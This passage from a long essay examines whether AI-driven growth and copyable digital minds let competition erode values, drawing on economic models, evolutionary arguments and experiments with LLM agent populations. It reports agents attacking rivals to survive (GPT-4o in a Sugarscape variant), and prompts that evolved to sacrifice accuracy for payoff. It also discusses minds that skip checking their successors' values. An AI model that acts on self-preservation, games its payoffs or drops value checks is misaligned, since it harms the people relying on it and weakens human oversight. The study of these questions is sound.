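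In the extreme scenario, AI affects about half of the tasks that office and professional workers did in 2025, and does most of them without human help. By 2030, output is 32.4% higher than it would have been without AI and is growing by more than 15% a year. Total labour income is only 0.5% higher, while income from capital is 81.4% higher. Labour's share of income falls from 60% to about 45%. Office and professional wages are 11.5% lower than they would have been, other wages are 33.6% higher, and unemployment reaches 11.9%.

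How the gains are divided depends on how easily people can add capital. In the main version, the average wage in the extreme scenario is 9.7% higher than it would be without AI. It is 9.2% lower if capital is much harder to add, and 30.1% higher if people can add capital without limit at a constant return. Owners of existing capital gain most when capital is hard to add.

Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, stresses that a smaller share of a larger economy can leave workers no poorer. He extended the model to ten years and found that workers as a whole would need compensation only in the modest scenario, where growth is too small to make up for their smaller share. He also expects less disruption than the model implies, because retiring accountants need no retraining and young people can choose nursing instead. Korinek and colleagues are more worried about the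 transition. In their extreme case, keeping office and professional workers' income on its previous path would take transfers of about 9% of output, and no government has compensated people for technological change on that scale.

We can learn little from these results about a world full of digital minds, because the model treats AI as capital, leaves out advanced robots and stops after four years. It also omits some of the ways AI could speed up its own development. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* includes among the criticisms it lists that some economists regarded the extreme scenario as more of a thought experiment, while others thought the model might understate how much AI could accelerate technological progress. The model does show that income from ownership can soar within a few years while total income from work hardly changes.

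### One owner and a thousand copies

Suppose a woman owns a site with enough power to run exactly 1,000 digital minds, and there is nowhere else to run them. A thousand copies of an accountant rent space there. Each earns $10 a day, and its computer and electricity cost $4 a day to supply. Any number of further copies would pay up to $6 a day in rent on top of that $4, so she can charge $6, and each copy spends all $10 on staying in existence.

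The owner collects $6,000 a day in rent. If she needs $100 to live on, she has $5,900 of slack, while the thousand accountants have none. Average slack across all 1,001 minds is nearly $6 a day, although none of them has that amount.

Now suppose the economy grows and customers pay $20 a day for an accountant. The owner raises her charge to $16 and collects $16,000. The copies have nothing left, just as before. If each copy had owned its place on the site, the same technology and wage would have left it with $16 of slack.

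Her income lasts only while places are scarce. If other people build enough sites, competition for tenants will push the rent down to the $4 it costs to supply a computer and electricity. Chip owners face this danger more than landowners do, because manufacturers can make more chips but nobody can make more of the Earth's surface. Korinek notes that a leading AI chip cost about $60,000 in 2024, but he is certain that the same computing power will become much cheaper within a few years.

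The number of owners also matters. Suppose customers go back to paying $10 and the rent stays at $6,000 a day. The woman leaves the site to her children, and the number of heirs doubles every generation. After six generations there are 64 heirs with about $94 a day each, which is less than the $100 they each need. Owners can return to subsistence, as peasants do, unless their rents grow at least as fast as their numbers or they keep their families small.

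### Whose slack grows

Fast growth driven by AI is most likely to increase the slack of people who own inputs that stay scarce. They can spend this slack on values that do not increase their number of successors, if the law still protects their property and they do not need the slack to compete with other owners. How long such values would last depends on whether owners would themselves face selection, which is a separate question.

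People who live on wages may also gain slack for a time. In Restrepo's model, they keep it as long as replacing them takes expensive computing power and the AI economy does not outbid them for land and energy. After that they would depend on transfers, which someone would have to keep deciding to pay. Korinek points out that a very small share of a rapidly growing economy could compensate the workers who lose out.

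Digital minds that rent their hardware gain no slack from growth if others can copy freely. They could have some slack if law or custom limited copying, if they owned their hardware, or if an owner chose to pay for more than their work required. Hanson assumes that the cost of running an emulation is proportional to its speed, so a mind that costs $10 a day at full speed would cost one cent a day at a thousandth of that speed. An emulation with modest savings could therefore retire to a very slow life of leisure, though it would have little influence on a world that moved a thousand times faster.

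Whether growth prolongs the dreamtime depends on whose income one measures. At the rates in Hanson's growth model, output rises about 90-fold in a decade. If humans keep their share of the capital, their income per head rises nearly 80-fold, and they are freer than ever to hold values that leave them with fewer successors. Over the same decade, the number of workers, almost all of them machines, grows about 2,900-fold. Each machine's wage falls to about 1/32 of its original level, and all of it still pays for hardware.

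## Theories of whether competition changes values or only behaviour

A digital mind that spends its whole wage on hardware has nothing left to spend on music. It may still love music, like a tenant farmer who never has time to play. Or it may be one of a million copies of a mind that never cared for music, because minds that did care earned too little to pay for copies. If incomes rose again, we could tell which had happened, because music lovers would start playing, while minds that never cared for music would spend the extra money on something else.

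Theorists disagree about whether competition changes values or only behaviour. The answer depends largely on whether minds can put off pursuing what they value while they compete, and on whether the competition ever ends.

### How competition could wear values away

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, imagined two ways in which competition among advanced minds could destroy most of what people care about. In one, emulations rent parts of minds from one another, starting with an arithmetic module for doing accounts and later adding modules for writing and making decisions. Modules that follow a common standard work together best, so they spread. An emulation that does everything itself gradually loses out to more efficient rivals. Bostrom thought this might end in a rich, intricate society with nobody conscious in it. He allowed that human-like minds might turn out to be the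 most efficient kind, but saw no strong reason to count on that.

In his other scenario, the workers stay conscious but have no fun. Humour, friendship and art helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but they may not help minds whose success depends on drudgery that improves "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure." Bostrom presented both scenarios to challenge the belief that evolution naturally leads to better things, not as predictions.

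In Bostrom's account, surplus income is temporary because it depends on people wanting few children and taking years to raise them. Someone who simply wanted as many descendants as possible would donate sperm or eggs at every opportunity, and hardly anyone does. Bostrom concludes that human desires have not adapted to modern conditions. Selection would slowly adapt them, but copying minds could end the surplus much sooner.

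But people danced and told jokes long before they were rich, so slack can't be the only thing that keeps such habits alive. Bostrom suggests that many of them also survive because they work as signals. A peacock's tail signals health because only a healthy bird can carry it, and a good joke signals a quick mind. He gives several reasons to doubt that signalling would protect these habits in future. Many displays exist to attract mates, and digital minds can reproduce without them. An auditor could also inspect a mind directly instead of judging it by its displays. And a display can work as a signal without being worth anything in itself. Chiefs of the Kwakiutl, a people of the Pacific Northwest, competed for prestige by destroying large amounts of their own wealth.

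Bostrom also distinguishes two possible outcomes for minds that live for more than work. They might run out of resources and die, or they might survive, even in undiminished numbers, while their share of the population and its wealth shrinks towards zero. He regards both as disasters, because even in the milder case, minds that live only to multiply would take resources that others could have used for something worthwhile. Someone who cares mainly that good lives continue somewhere would find the milder case much easier to accept.

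The writer Scott Alexander made a similar argument in 2014 with a story about rats on an island. While the island is nearly empty, the rats have plenty of food and make art. Once it fills up, a few of them give up art to spend more time looking for food. They survive slightly more often than the others, and after some generations no rat makes art. Alexander sees the same pattern in sweatshops and arms races. One competitor gains an advantage by sacrificing something it values, but the advantage soon disappears because its rivals have to make the same sacrifice.

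Alexander thinks surplus resources are one of the few things holding this process back. He compares modern wealth to a whale carcass that sinks to the sea floor, where the first animals to find it feast until their numbers catch up with the food. The other restraints are physical limits, agreements, and the need to please customers, workers and voters. He expects technology to weaken several of them. For example, a coffee grower has to treat his pickers well enough to keep them, but he would no longer need to if a robot could pick the coffee.

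The story of the rats conflates loving art with making it. Crowding explains why the rats stop making art, but their love of art, like the poor farmer's love of music, would disappear only if something else removed it. Disuse might be enough among animals that learn from their elders, since young rats that never encounter art can't learn to love it. Disuse need not have the same effect on a digital mind, which could store an unused preference for a thousand years.

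### Slack that pays for itself

Alexander later argued in *Studies On Slack* (2020) that slack can make competitors stronger. He imagines animals that could evolve eyes only by acquiring three parts one after another, which are useless until all three are present. Each part makes the animal need 1% more food. If the fittest animals always survived and the rest always died, an animal with one part would leave no descendants, and the species would never evolve eyes.

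Now suppose that each part reduces its owner's number of offspring by 1%, and that survival depends heavily on chance. After 100 generations, the ratio of animals with one part to the others has typically fallen to about 37% of its original value. That leaves plenty of time for some of them to acquire the remaining parts. Competition is still necessary for eyes to spread, though a few animals might end up with eyes by luck without it.

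No animal can give itself slack of this kind, since an individual that competes less hard loses. Alexander describes an experiment in which scientists wiped out groups of insects that grew too large, hoping the others would evolve smaller families. The insects evolved to eat each other's young instead. He thinks restraint can evolve when a group has binding rules and competes with groups that have different ones. Human bodies, for example, contain many defences against cancer because bodies without them died young. Universities that give researchers secure jobs may also gain in reputation over those that review everyone each year, because their researchers can attempt projects that take ten years to produce results.

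A habit that is maladaptive in the dreamtime, because it leaves its holders with fewer successors, could still be an early step towards something useful, like the first part of an eye. But nobody can tell in advance which habits will turn out this way, and competition between groups protects slack only if it eventually helps the group compete. A university that used its researchers' free time for music would gain no advantage over its rivals. Alexander admits that his picture of universities is optimistic. Universities also seldom close, so selection among them is probably weak.

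### Competing now and enjoying it later

Bostrom's cardigan knitters fall behind because they knit while their rivals work. They could work as many hours as their rivals and knit once the competition is over. AI safety researchers call the general version of this idea the strategy-stealing assumption. Under this assumption, agents with good values can copy whatever a rival does to gain resources, without falling behind. The name comes from a game theory proof that the second player in certain games can't have a winning strategy, because the first player could make a harmless opening move and then use the same strategy.

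Waiting to spend can make a large difference. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth and earn 5% a year on their investments. The first group reinvests everything. The second spends 1% of its wealth on art each year, so it grows at 4%. After 500 years, the first group is about 120 times as rich as the second. If the second group had also waited, it would own half of their combined wealth and could spend its whole share on art.

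One estimate applies this reasoning to two civilisations that spread between galaxies. One wants to fill the universe with happy lives, and the other wants only to spread. Both send out probes that build more probes wherever they land. Such a probe must carry vast technical knowledge, so an instruction to create happy lives at the end of the journey might increase its data by only one part in a billion. Data would be a small part of the probe's mass, so the addition might slow it by one part in a trillion. Over 10 billion light-years, it would fall behind by a hundredth of a light-year, which is far less than the effect of random delays.

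The estimate also requires the race to end and the probes to keep their purpose until then. The expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach, so settlers will eventually run out of places to go. Error-correcting codes can keep an instruction intact through far more copying than genes could survive. A reader objected that the plan calls for great foresight and self-control. The reply was that building self-control into a probe is easier than finding a person who has it.

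These figures are all guesses about machines nobody has built. Even if they are right, the two civilisations behave alike for billions of years before the happy lives begin. If the race never ended, they would always behave alike, and the better intentions of one would hardly matter.

An essay published in 2022 questions whether a mind can keep its purpose without becoming less competitive. Over a long competition, a mind will have to redesign itself or build more capable successors many times. A mind that cares what its successors want has to check them, which makes it slower than one that is happy for any successor to flourish. The essay gives a probability of at least 30% that competition will go on shaping values indefinitely for reasons like this.

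In a simple model, careful minds take twelve months to produce a new generation, while careless minds take ten because they skip checking that their successors share their values. Each generation doubles a group's resources. After ten years, the careful group's resources have grown 1,024-fold and the careless group's 4,096-fold, so careless minds own four-fifths of everything. But if each careless generation has only an 80% chance of passing on its values, just 7% of that group's resources still serve the values it started with. The resources serving those values have grown about 280-fold, much less than the careful group's. Competition in this model therefore favours carelessness but not the particular values that careless minds start with.

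The result depends on how much effort the checks take. Exact copies take almost none, and Bostrom expects advanced minds to be able to verify a copy before running it. But he points out that minds also change by learning, improving themselves and combining with others, and comparing a mind with the original cannot show where those changes will lead. A mind that refuses to change keeps its values but may fall behind in ability.

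### Losses that agreement can prevent, and rivals who won't agree

Arms races waste resources that everyone involved would rather keep. Two countries that each spend a fifth of their income on weapons would be just as safe, and much richer, if each spent a twentieth. Neither trusts the other to make the cut, but better ways of verifying promises could solve that. Much of what Alexander describes is similar, because the rats, the factory owners and the generals would all welcome a binding agreement to stop.

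An agreement to slow down does not help against a rival that wants the race for its own sake. One philosopher calls such agents "locusts." An agent that wants paperclips needs resources left over to make them, so it has a reason to avoid waste and to bargain. A locust wants only to grow, so it would burn a galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner, and nobody can offer it anything in exchange for slowing down. The strategy-stealing assumption fails here because anyone who copied the locust completely would have nothing left to enjoy.

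How much this matters depends on how much faster the locusts travel by burning everything. Suppose the two civilisations start 10 light-years apart, and the locusts race for galaxies on the other civilisation's side. If they are 1% faster, they make up the 10 light-years after travelling 1,000, and they reach almost everything first. If they are faster by one part in a million, they catch up after 10 million light-years, which still leaves them most of the galaxies within reach. If the gain is one part in a trillion, they would need 10 trillion light-years, a thousand times the longest journey in the estimate. The dividing line is at about one part in a billion, and nobody knows which side of it real probes would fall on.

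It also matters whether the first to arrive can keep what they find. Some people who have thought about war in space expect defenders to have the advantage, because attackers must cross huge distances with only what they can carry. One of them puts the probability of a defensive advantage at about 80%. If attackers have the advantage, peaceful settlers would have to spend heavily on weapons to hold off neighbours who enjoy building them.

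The same philosopher lists other handicaps that good values might carry. Most turn out to depend on circumstances:

- Scruples. Agents who refuse to lie or steal give up some ways of winning. The cost is high in a single encounter with a stranger and may be negative among traders who meet again and remember.
- Dependants. People who care about humans have to protect them. Feeding them would cost little in the long run, since humanity now uses about one part in 20 trillion of the sun's power. Defending them against attack could cost much more, especially early on.
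- Caution. Reckless agents may win if their mistakes are rarely fatal. If reckless groups grow 2.2-fold per generation while cautious ones double, recklessness pays when 5% of the reckless groups destroy themselves each time, but not when 10% do.
- Persuasion. Some values may be easier to talk people into than others. This matters among minds that can change one another's opinions, and hardly at all among probes with fixed instructions.

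Caution, unlike the rest, is partly a matter of judgement. A reckless agent may be making a mistake even by its own standards, but its recklessness could still spread.

Pure locusts, minds that want nothing except growth, may never exist. Selection works only on variants that arise, and no one has an obvious reason to build such a mind. But a population could still move towards locusts without anyone designing one, because among minds that differ slightly, those that care a little more about growing and a little less about anything else may become more common each generation.

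People also disagree about how bad a world of locusts would be. Its inhabitants would have to be intelligent enough to build starships and outwit each other. They would also be conscious if consciousness comes with any mind that understands itself and its surroundings. It is harder to see why they would be happy, or kind to anyone too weak to be useful to them.

### Why preventing it might take a world authority

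Bostrom considered two ways to stop competition from favouring minds like these. People could try to prevent such minds from arising, but some people alive today would copy themselves without limit and give up leisure to do it. Alternatively, a government could change the incentives by taxing the renting of mind-modules and subsidising minds that remain whole, until whole minds multiplied as fast as the others.

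He doubted that a free market would do this by itself. Powerful rivals might rob the minds he wanted to protect or get the law changed in their own favour. Values might also be lost gradually, even if everyone had the same number of offspring. If 1% of each generation came to care only about growth and nobody moved the other way, only 37% would keep the old values after 100 generations. Finally, millions of people might want good lives to exist in the far future, but each could leave the others to pay for them.

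A single country could not solve the problem either. If its taxes lowered its growth from 4% to 3% a year while an equally large rival kept growing at 4%, the rival would own 72% of their combined wealth after a century. The country's leaders might foresee this and drop the taxes long before then. Bostrom concluded that only a "singleton", a world order with one final decision-maker and no outside competitors, could control evolution. It might be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or a lasting alliance.

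The argument is sound if competition between countries is fierce and the subsidy is expensive. If whole minds are only slightly less efficient, a country might subsidise them for thousands of years. Even a singleton would need to stop rivals from emerging within it, which could require close surveillance of everyone and bans on many experiments. A bad singleton would have no competitor to replace it. Someone who fears locusts therefore has to weigh that danger against the risk of permanent tyranny or stagnation.

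### How markets select among owners

People who own scarce land, energy or chips have slack even when wages are at subsistence. Economists have modelled whether competition among such owners would change which preferences they have. In these models nobody works, dies or has children. Investors differ only in how much they save and how they bet, and economists work out who ends up with the wealth.

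Lawrence Blume and David Easley found in 1992 that when all investors save at the same rate, those whose bets make their wealth grow fastest on average eventually hold almost all the wealth. An investor with accurate beliefs can still lose out by betting too timidly or too boldly. In 2000, Alvaro Sandroni let investors choose how much to save and found that if they are equally patient and can bet on every possible event, those with accurate beliefs end up with almost all the wealth. Blume and Easley later showed that this can fail when some bets are unavailable, because a mistaken belief may lead an investor to save more than better-informed rivals.

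Hongjun Yan brought these influences together in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (2008). He gave each investor a survival index:

I = ρ + γg + δ²/2

Here ρ is impatience, the rate at which the investor discounts future enjoyment, and g is the economy's long-run growth rate. The term γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal as the investor gets richer, and δ is the error in her estimate of the growth rate, divided by the yearly volatility of output. The investor with the lowest index ends up with almost everything.

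Growth enters the formula because it affects saving. In a growing economy, people expect to be richer in the future. Someone with a high γ will get little pleasure from an extra pound next year, so she would rather spend it now. If output isn't growing, she doesn't have this reason to spend early, so γ doesn't matter.

Anna and Ben both have accurate beliefs, so δ is zero for each. Anna is more patient, with a ρ of 1% against Ben's 2%. But her γ is 3 and his is 1, so she cares much more about keeping her consumption steady over time. The table shows who wins at different growth rates. Once the winner owns nearly everything, the loser's share of consumption shrinks at a yearly rate equal to the gap between their indexes divided by the loser's γ.

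| Growth of output | Anna's index | Ben's index | Survivor | Loser's share halves about every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 2% | Anna | 69 years |
| 2% | 7% | 4% | Ben | 69 years |
| 45% | 136% | 47% | Ben | 2.3 years |

Anna's patience lets her win when output is constant. She loses when growth exceeds 0.5%, and at 45%, the rate in Hanson's model of an economy with machine minds, her share collapses within a few years. Fast growth can therefore change which preference wins and make it take over much sooner, rather than relaxing selection.

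But Anna never becomes poor. At 2% growth her consumption still rises by 1% a year, and at 45% it rises by about 15%. She loses in the milder of Bostrom's two senses, by falling behind while getting richer. Growth has left her freer to live as she likes, but it has made her position worse if she wants people like her to shape the future.

Selection against false beliefs can be very slow. Suppose two equally patient investors both have a γ of 1 and start with equal wealth, in an economy whose output has a yearly volatility of 10%. One of them overestimates the economy's growth by one percentage point, so her δ is 0.1, which adds only half a percentage point to her index. It typically takes about 139 years before she has half as much wealth as the other investor. Even then, she has more than a one-in-four chance of being the richer one, because luck plays such a large part. Yan also stressed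 this slowness, which fits Hanson's claim that wealth lets people keep their delusions, at least when the delusions lead to modest mistakes.

These models give the strategy-stealing assumption some support. The market selects against investors who spend early, but the index doesn't depend on what they buy. An investor who spends her money on temples does as well as one who spends it on yachts, provided they are equally patient and well informed and have the same γ.

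The models also show how a locust would win. When growth is 2% and Ben owns nearly everything, his investments return 4% a year and he spends half of that return. If another investor held the same assets and never spent anything, their wealth would at first grow 2 percentage points a year faster than Ben's. Ben could keep up only by giving up all his own spending. The models assume that courts protect everyone's property and that preferences never change, so they leave out theft, persuasion and heirs with different tastes, any of which could matter more than a gap of a few percentage points.

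### Whether competition made people kind

In a talk in December 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that people in this debate judge competition too harshly, because human values came from Malthusian competition. People who helped each other survived better than people who fought alone, so evolution produced affection and friendship. Curiosity and play helped people learn, and anger and even envy helped them punish cheats and restrain bullies. Societies later turned these feelings into ideals such as justice, charity and honour, which helped large numbers of people work together.

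Millidge also doubts that competition makes everyone alike. Plankton have long competed for sunlight in an ocean that looks much the same everywhere, yet no single species has taken over. An organism that uses more energy for one ability has less for others, so specialising helps. Also, as one species spreads, others benefit from getting better at eating or resisting it, which reduces its advantage. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection. Similarly, in rock, paper, scissors, paper becomes a better choice as more people choose rock.

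Millidge almost entirely disagrees with those who see slack as the refuge of everything good. He argues that most ways of moving away from a well-adapted state are bad, so a population without competition drifts at random into strange habits that few people would value. This resembles Hanson's fear of cultural drift. Alexander's imaginary animals also need competition before eyes can spread, so Alexander and Millidge agree more than their conclusions suggest. But a maladaptive habit can still be good, such as using one's slack to care for stray animals.

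Millidge's account works only under certain conditions, most of which come from the theory of repeated games. Two traders each gain 3 if both are honest and 1 if both cheat. A trader who cheats an honest partner gains 5. In a single deal, cheating pays. Now suppose that after each deal there is a probability w of another one, and that someone who has been cheated never trusts that partner again. Honesty pays if

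3/(1 − w) ≥ 5 + w/(1 − w)

which holds when w is at least one half. The traders must therefore expect to meet again, and they must remember what happened.

They must also have similar power. If one trader is so strong that he gains 4 even when both cheat, he can never do better by being honest, however often they meet. Millidge adds that weaker minds can still form an alliance against a mind that is stronger than any one of them but not stronger than all of them together.

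Another of Millidge's conditions is limited computing power. People follow rules such as "don't steal" partly because they can't work out the consequences of every possible theft. A mind that could would not need the rule, and might behave honestly for centuries while still calculating before every deal whether to cheat. Millidge accepts that AI systems may not meet several of these conditions, because they might differ enormously in power, merge, or read each other's thoughts so well that none could cheat. He also sees reasons to expect them to cooperate more than people do, since they could share thoughts directly and remember every past dealing.

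Several commenters on the talk thought he had confused useful behaviour with real values. A person who helps a friend only because it benefits him will stop when it no longer does. One critic compared such habits to using a particular kind of appointment calendar, which people give up as soon as they find a better one. Friendship in the full sense means caring about the friend for his own sake, which the game does not require. Another reader pointed out that companies have reputations and keep agreements, yet a world containing only companies would be dead.

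Others asked who would belong to the alliances. People cooperate widely with each other and still treat most animals badly, because animals can't retaliate or offer much in trade. Digital minds might treat humans the same way. Evolution could also have made social, tool-using creatures with different feelings from ours, so even a cooperative society of AI systems might contain little we would recognise as love. In a reply, a commenter who appears to be Millidge himself accepts much of this. He claims only that competition can produce goodness and did so in human evolution, and he agrees that future cooperation might leave humans out.

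Millidge explains persuasively where kindness came from, but we can't infer from this whether it would last. Human ancestors lived in small groups, met the same people all their lives and couldn't copy themselves, and selection favoured affection under those conditions. Bostrom accepts that pleasures such as friendship were once adaptive but worries that they may stop being so when conditions change.

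Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, helps to explain why values and behaviour can differ in this way. An animal would die before natural selection could correct its mistakes, so animals evolved feelings that steer them away from danger beforehand. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before any poison can kill it. The animal goes on disliking bitterness even where every bitter berry is harmless. Human affection may work similarly. People feel it towards pets and strangers who will never repay them, and selection would need many generations to remove it.

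Heylighen argues that large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, have no such history. In his view, they absorb human values from their training text but have no drive of their own to survive, dominate or compete for resources. If he is right, they are not locusts and have no built-in tendency to become them. But selection can act on things that want nothing. Plankton multiply without wanting to, and a model that never tried to spread could still become common if people ran more copies of it than of its rivals.

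## Experiments with populations of AI agents under selection

Researchers have evolved populations of AI agents in small simulated markets by removing unsuccessful agents and copying the rest. Others have made AI agents compete for energy, food, customers or votes. Testing Hanson's claim would require agents that inherit values, some way for successful agents to multiply, and a comparison between rich and poor conditions. Most experiments so far have only one or two of these.

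### A market the agents knew nothing about

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, gave 20 AI agents an arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds, typically to find the difference between two products of five-digit numbers. All the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions an agent reads before each task. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, it paid a fine of 500 for a wrong answer. In the other, it paid no fine for mistakes but paid 1 unit for every token (a word or part of a word) it wrote.

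An agent went bankrupt when its balance fell below zero. The researchers then picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random, had the same model rewrite its prompt with some variation, and gave the new prompt to a replacement. This met the three conditions for selection: prompts varied, replacements inherited them, and profitable prompts left more copies. The agents did not know the payment rules, received no feedback and had no memory of earlier rounds, so they could not adjust their behaviour to make money.

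Most of the original agents were heading for bankruptcy. In the market with fines, an agent had to be right 80% of the time to break even. Average accuracy in round 1 was 37%, and at that rate an agent loses 215 units a round and uses up its starting balance in about five rounds. In the other market, an agent broke even at 100 tokens per answer, and the original agents used about three times as many. The table shows averages over ten runs of each condition.

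| Condition | Accuracy, round 1 | Accuracy, round 25 | Tokens, round 1 | Tokens, round 25 | Founders with descendants at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors fined | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 | 5.1 of 20 |
| Tokens charged | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 | 1.3 of 20 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 | 6.7 of 20 |

Accuracy collapsed in the second market, although nothing there punished it, because the model mostly gets such problems right by writing out the steps, and every step uses tokens. Across all 1,751 agents, accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect match, and it was about as strong within each condition. Prompts that discouraged writing out the steps saved money, so they spread, and wrong answers became more common. Late prompts in this market included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory", while the market with fines produced "Double-check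 your calculations".

In the neutral condition there were no payments. Each round, the researchers removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of other agents, also chosen at random. Prompts still varied and passed to new agents, but an agent's success did not affect whether its prompt spread. This control is needed because the model that rewrites the prompts might tend to change them in certain ways, such as adding detail, which could look like selection. Accuracy in the neutral population rose from 38% to 67%, although with only ten runs this could be chance.

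Relative to the neutral population, the fines raised accuracy by 27 percentage points, rather than the 57 measured from the starting figure. Charging for tokens lowered accuracy by 57 points rather than 27. Pilgrim and colleagues could not show that selection caused the higher token use in the market with fines, because token use also rose in the neutral population.

Competition drove out accuracy in the token market much as it drove out art in Alexander's story of the rats. But selection changed which prompts were common while leaving the underlying model the same, so an agent with one of the old prompts would have solved as many problems as before.

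The experiment also did not vary how much agents earned per answer, so it can't show the effect of slack. By the last round, the average agent facing fines made a profit of about 70 units a round, while the average agent paying for tokens was still losing 60. This fits the replacement rates, which averaged 0.74 agents a round under the fines and 1.99 under the token charge.

### How agents behave when jobs or food run short

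In *The Energy Society*, Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026) varied scarcity, but their agents could not reproduce. Five agents, each running on a different small model, used energy for every token they wrote, and larger models used more per token. They earned energy by answering exam questions. An agent that ran out shut down, and could restart only if another agent donated energy to it. Each run had either 12 or 6 questions a round. Agents were instructed to maximise either their own energy or the group's total. Each combination had five runs of 30 rounds.

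| Goal and number of jobs | Rounds active, three smallest models (average) | Rounds active, second-largest model | Rounds active, largest model | Share of most frequent donor's actions spent donating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive, 12 jobs | 30 | 14.0 | 5.2 | 0% |
| Competitive, 6 jobs | 30 | 9.2 | 7.2 | 0% |
| Cooperative, 12 jobs | 27.5 | 19.2 | 10.4 | 29% |
| Cooperative, 6 jobs | 27.9 | 14.0 | 9.8 | 24% |

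Halving the number of jobs shortened the second-largest model's life but barely affected the three smallest. Hansen and colleagues suggest that choosing from a shorter list took less thought, which saved energy. The goal in the prompt affected how agents treated each other much more than the number of jobs did. Agents with a competitive goal never donated, whether jobs were scarce or not. Under the cooperative goal, the most frequent donor gave so much that it shut down in two of five runs with 12 jobs and three of five with 6.

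The researchers also made energy more plentiful by setting the same low energy charge per token for every model, which halved the charge for the smallest models and cut it by two-thirds for the largest. Every agent then stayed active throughout and gained more energy than it used. None donated, even under the cooperative goal, since no agent had shut down. Agents in this small society gave because others needed help, and having more to spare did not lead them to give more.

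The agents rarely tried to harm each other. In another version with 12 jobs, an agent could pay 10 units to make a job worthless to everyone. Only one of the five models did this, four times, always under the competitive goal.

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), Masumori and Ikegami tested much more severe scarcity. They adapted Sugarscape, a 1996 computer model in which simple agents search a grid for food. In the prompt, they gave their agents no goal, but told them that they would die without energy and listed the actions they could take, including reproducing, sharing energy, and killing another agent to take its energy. When food was plentiful, the agents reproduced without being told to.

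In the harshest test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food available. OpenAI's GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials and two of Google's Gemini 2.5 models in 50%, while the other five models never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83% of trials. Adding one sentence that described the agent as a player in a simulation game cut GPT-4o's attack rate to 17%. All these percentages are multiples of one-sixth, so each may come from as few as six trials.

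Masumori and Ikegami conclude that training on human writing gives language models a survival instinct. If it does, the instinct is weak or uneven, because five of the eight models never attacked and one sentence changed GPT-4o's behaviour. In another experiment, researchers told agents to fetch treasure from the far side of a deadly patch of poison. GPT-4o obeyed in 33% of trials, compared with 100% when the path was safe. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro obeyed every time in both conditions.

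In these two studies, scarcity changed what agents did within their lifetimes, much as war changes whom Hanson's communities admire. It did not make any disposition more common through inheritance. Agents in the Energy Society had no offspring. Sugarscape agents could reproduce, but parents and offspring ran on the same model with the same basic instructions.

### Inherited morals in rich and poor settings

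In *Why Are We Moral?* (2025), Zhou, Tang and colleagues came closer to testing Hanson's claim, because they combined inherited values with different levels of scarcity. They simulated a band of hunter-gatherers using OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The agents could gather plants, hunt, share, rob, fight and have children. Each run began with eight agents, two of each moral type:

- Universal agents cared about everyone.
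- Reciprocal agents cared about those who cared about others in return.
- Kin-focused agents cared only about their family.
- Selfish agents cared only about themselves, and had children but did nothing for them.

Children inherited their parents' type exactly. The types affected behaviour, since a second model could identify an agent's type from its actions 89% of the time. The table shows the number of runs in which each type still had living members after 80 steps.

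| Setting | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful food (8 runs) | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarcer food (4 runs) | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Plentiful food, less time to talk (4 runs) | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Plentiful food, moral types hidden (4 runs) | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

When food was plentiful, kin-focused agents accepted help from universal agents and spent their own surplus on children. Once a family was large enough, it could look after itself. The Amish and Haredim similarly use prosperity to raise large families, so in both cases selection favours particular values without anyone starving.

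When food was scarcer, agents became more careful about whom they helped. Reciprocal agents shared with each other and shut out those who gave nothing back. Some selfish agents killed each other as rivals, and kin-focused agents attacked selfish ones before they could become a threat. Universal agents did best when agents couldn't see each other's moral types. They helped everyone and so didn't need to judge, whereas reciprocal agents sometimes mistook a generous stranger for a selfish one.

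Scarcity seems to have changed which moral types survived more than how many did. If slack protects maladaptive values, more types should survive when food is plentiful, but the average was only slightly higher, at 1.75 types per run compared with 1.5 when food was scarcer. Universal agents survived in half the runs at both food levels, though one might expect their unconditional generosity to depend on plentiful food. Selfish agents survived in a quarter of the runs at both levels.

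Even that is uncertain with so few runs. The largest change was in kin-focused agents, which survived in six of eight runs with plentiful food and none of four with scarcer food. If scarcity had no effect, a gap at least that large would occur about 6% of the time. Zhou and colleagues also write that selection strongly disfavours selfishness, but when food was plentiful, selfish agents survived as often as reciprocal ones.

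The outcome can also depend on which model the agents run on. In 2024, Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes studied agents playing a donor game, in which one player gives up resources so that another can gain. As Pilgrim and colleagues describe it, in each of ten generations the more successful half of the agents survived, and newcomers wrote their own strategies after receiving the survivors' advice. Cooperation increased among agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, decreased among those on GPT-4o, and did not reliably increase among those on Gemini 1.5.

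Millidge argued that repeated dealings can make honesty advantageous, but in Vallinder and Hughes's experiment, repeated play led to opposite results with different models. The experiment had no neutral condition, in which success doesn't affect which strategies are passed on, so the changes might reflect how each model tends to rewrite a strategy. A model that adds a little generosity with each rewrite would become more cooperative over the generations even without selection.

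### Competition for customers, votes and contracts

Competition can also change an agent without selection among a population. In *Moloch's Bargain*, whose title refers to Alexander's 2014 essay, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to win over an audience with sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Another AI system, playing 20 different characters, chose between pairs of messages. El and Zou then retrained each model on the messages most of the characters preferred. In one version, they also trained it to predict the characters' comments.

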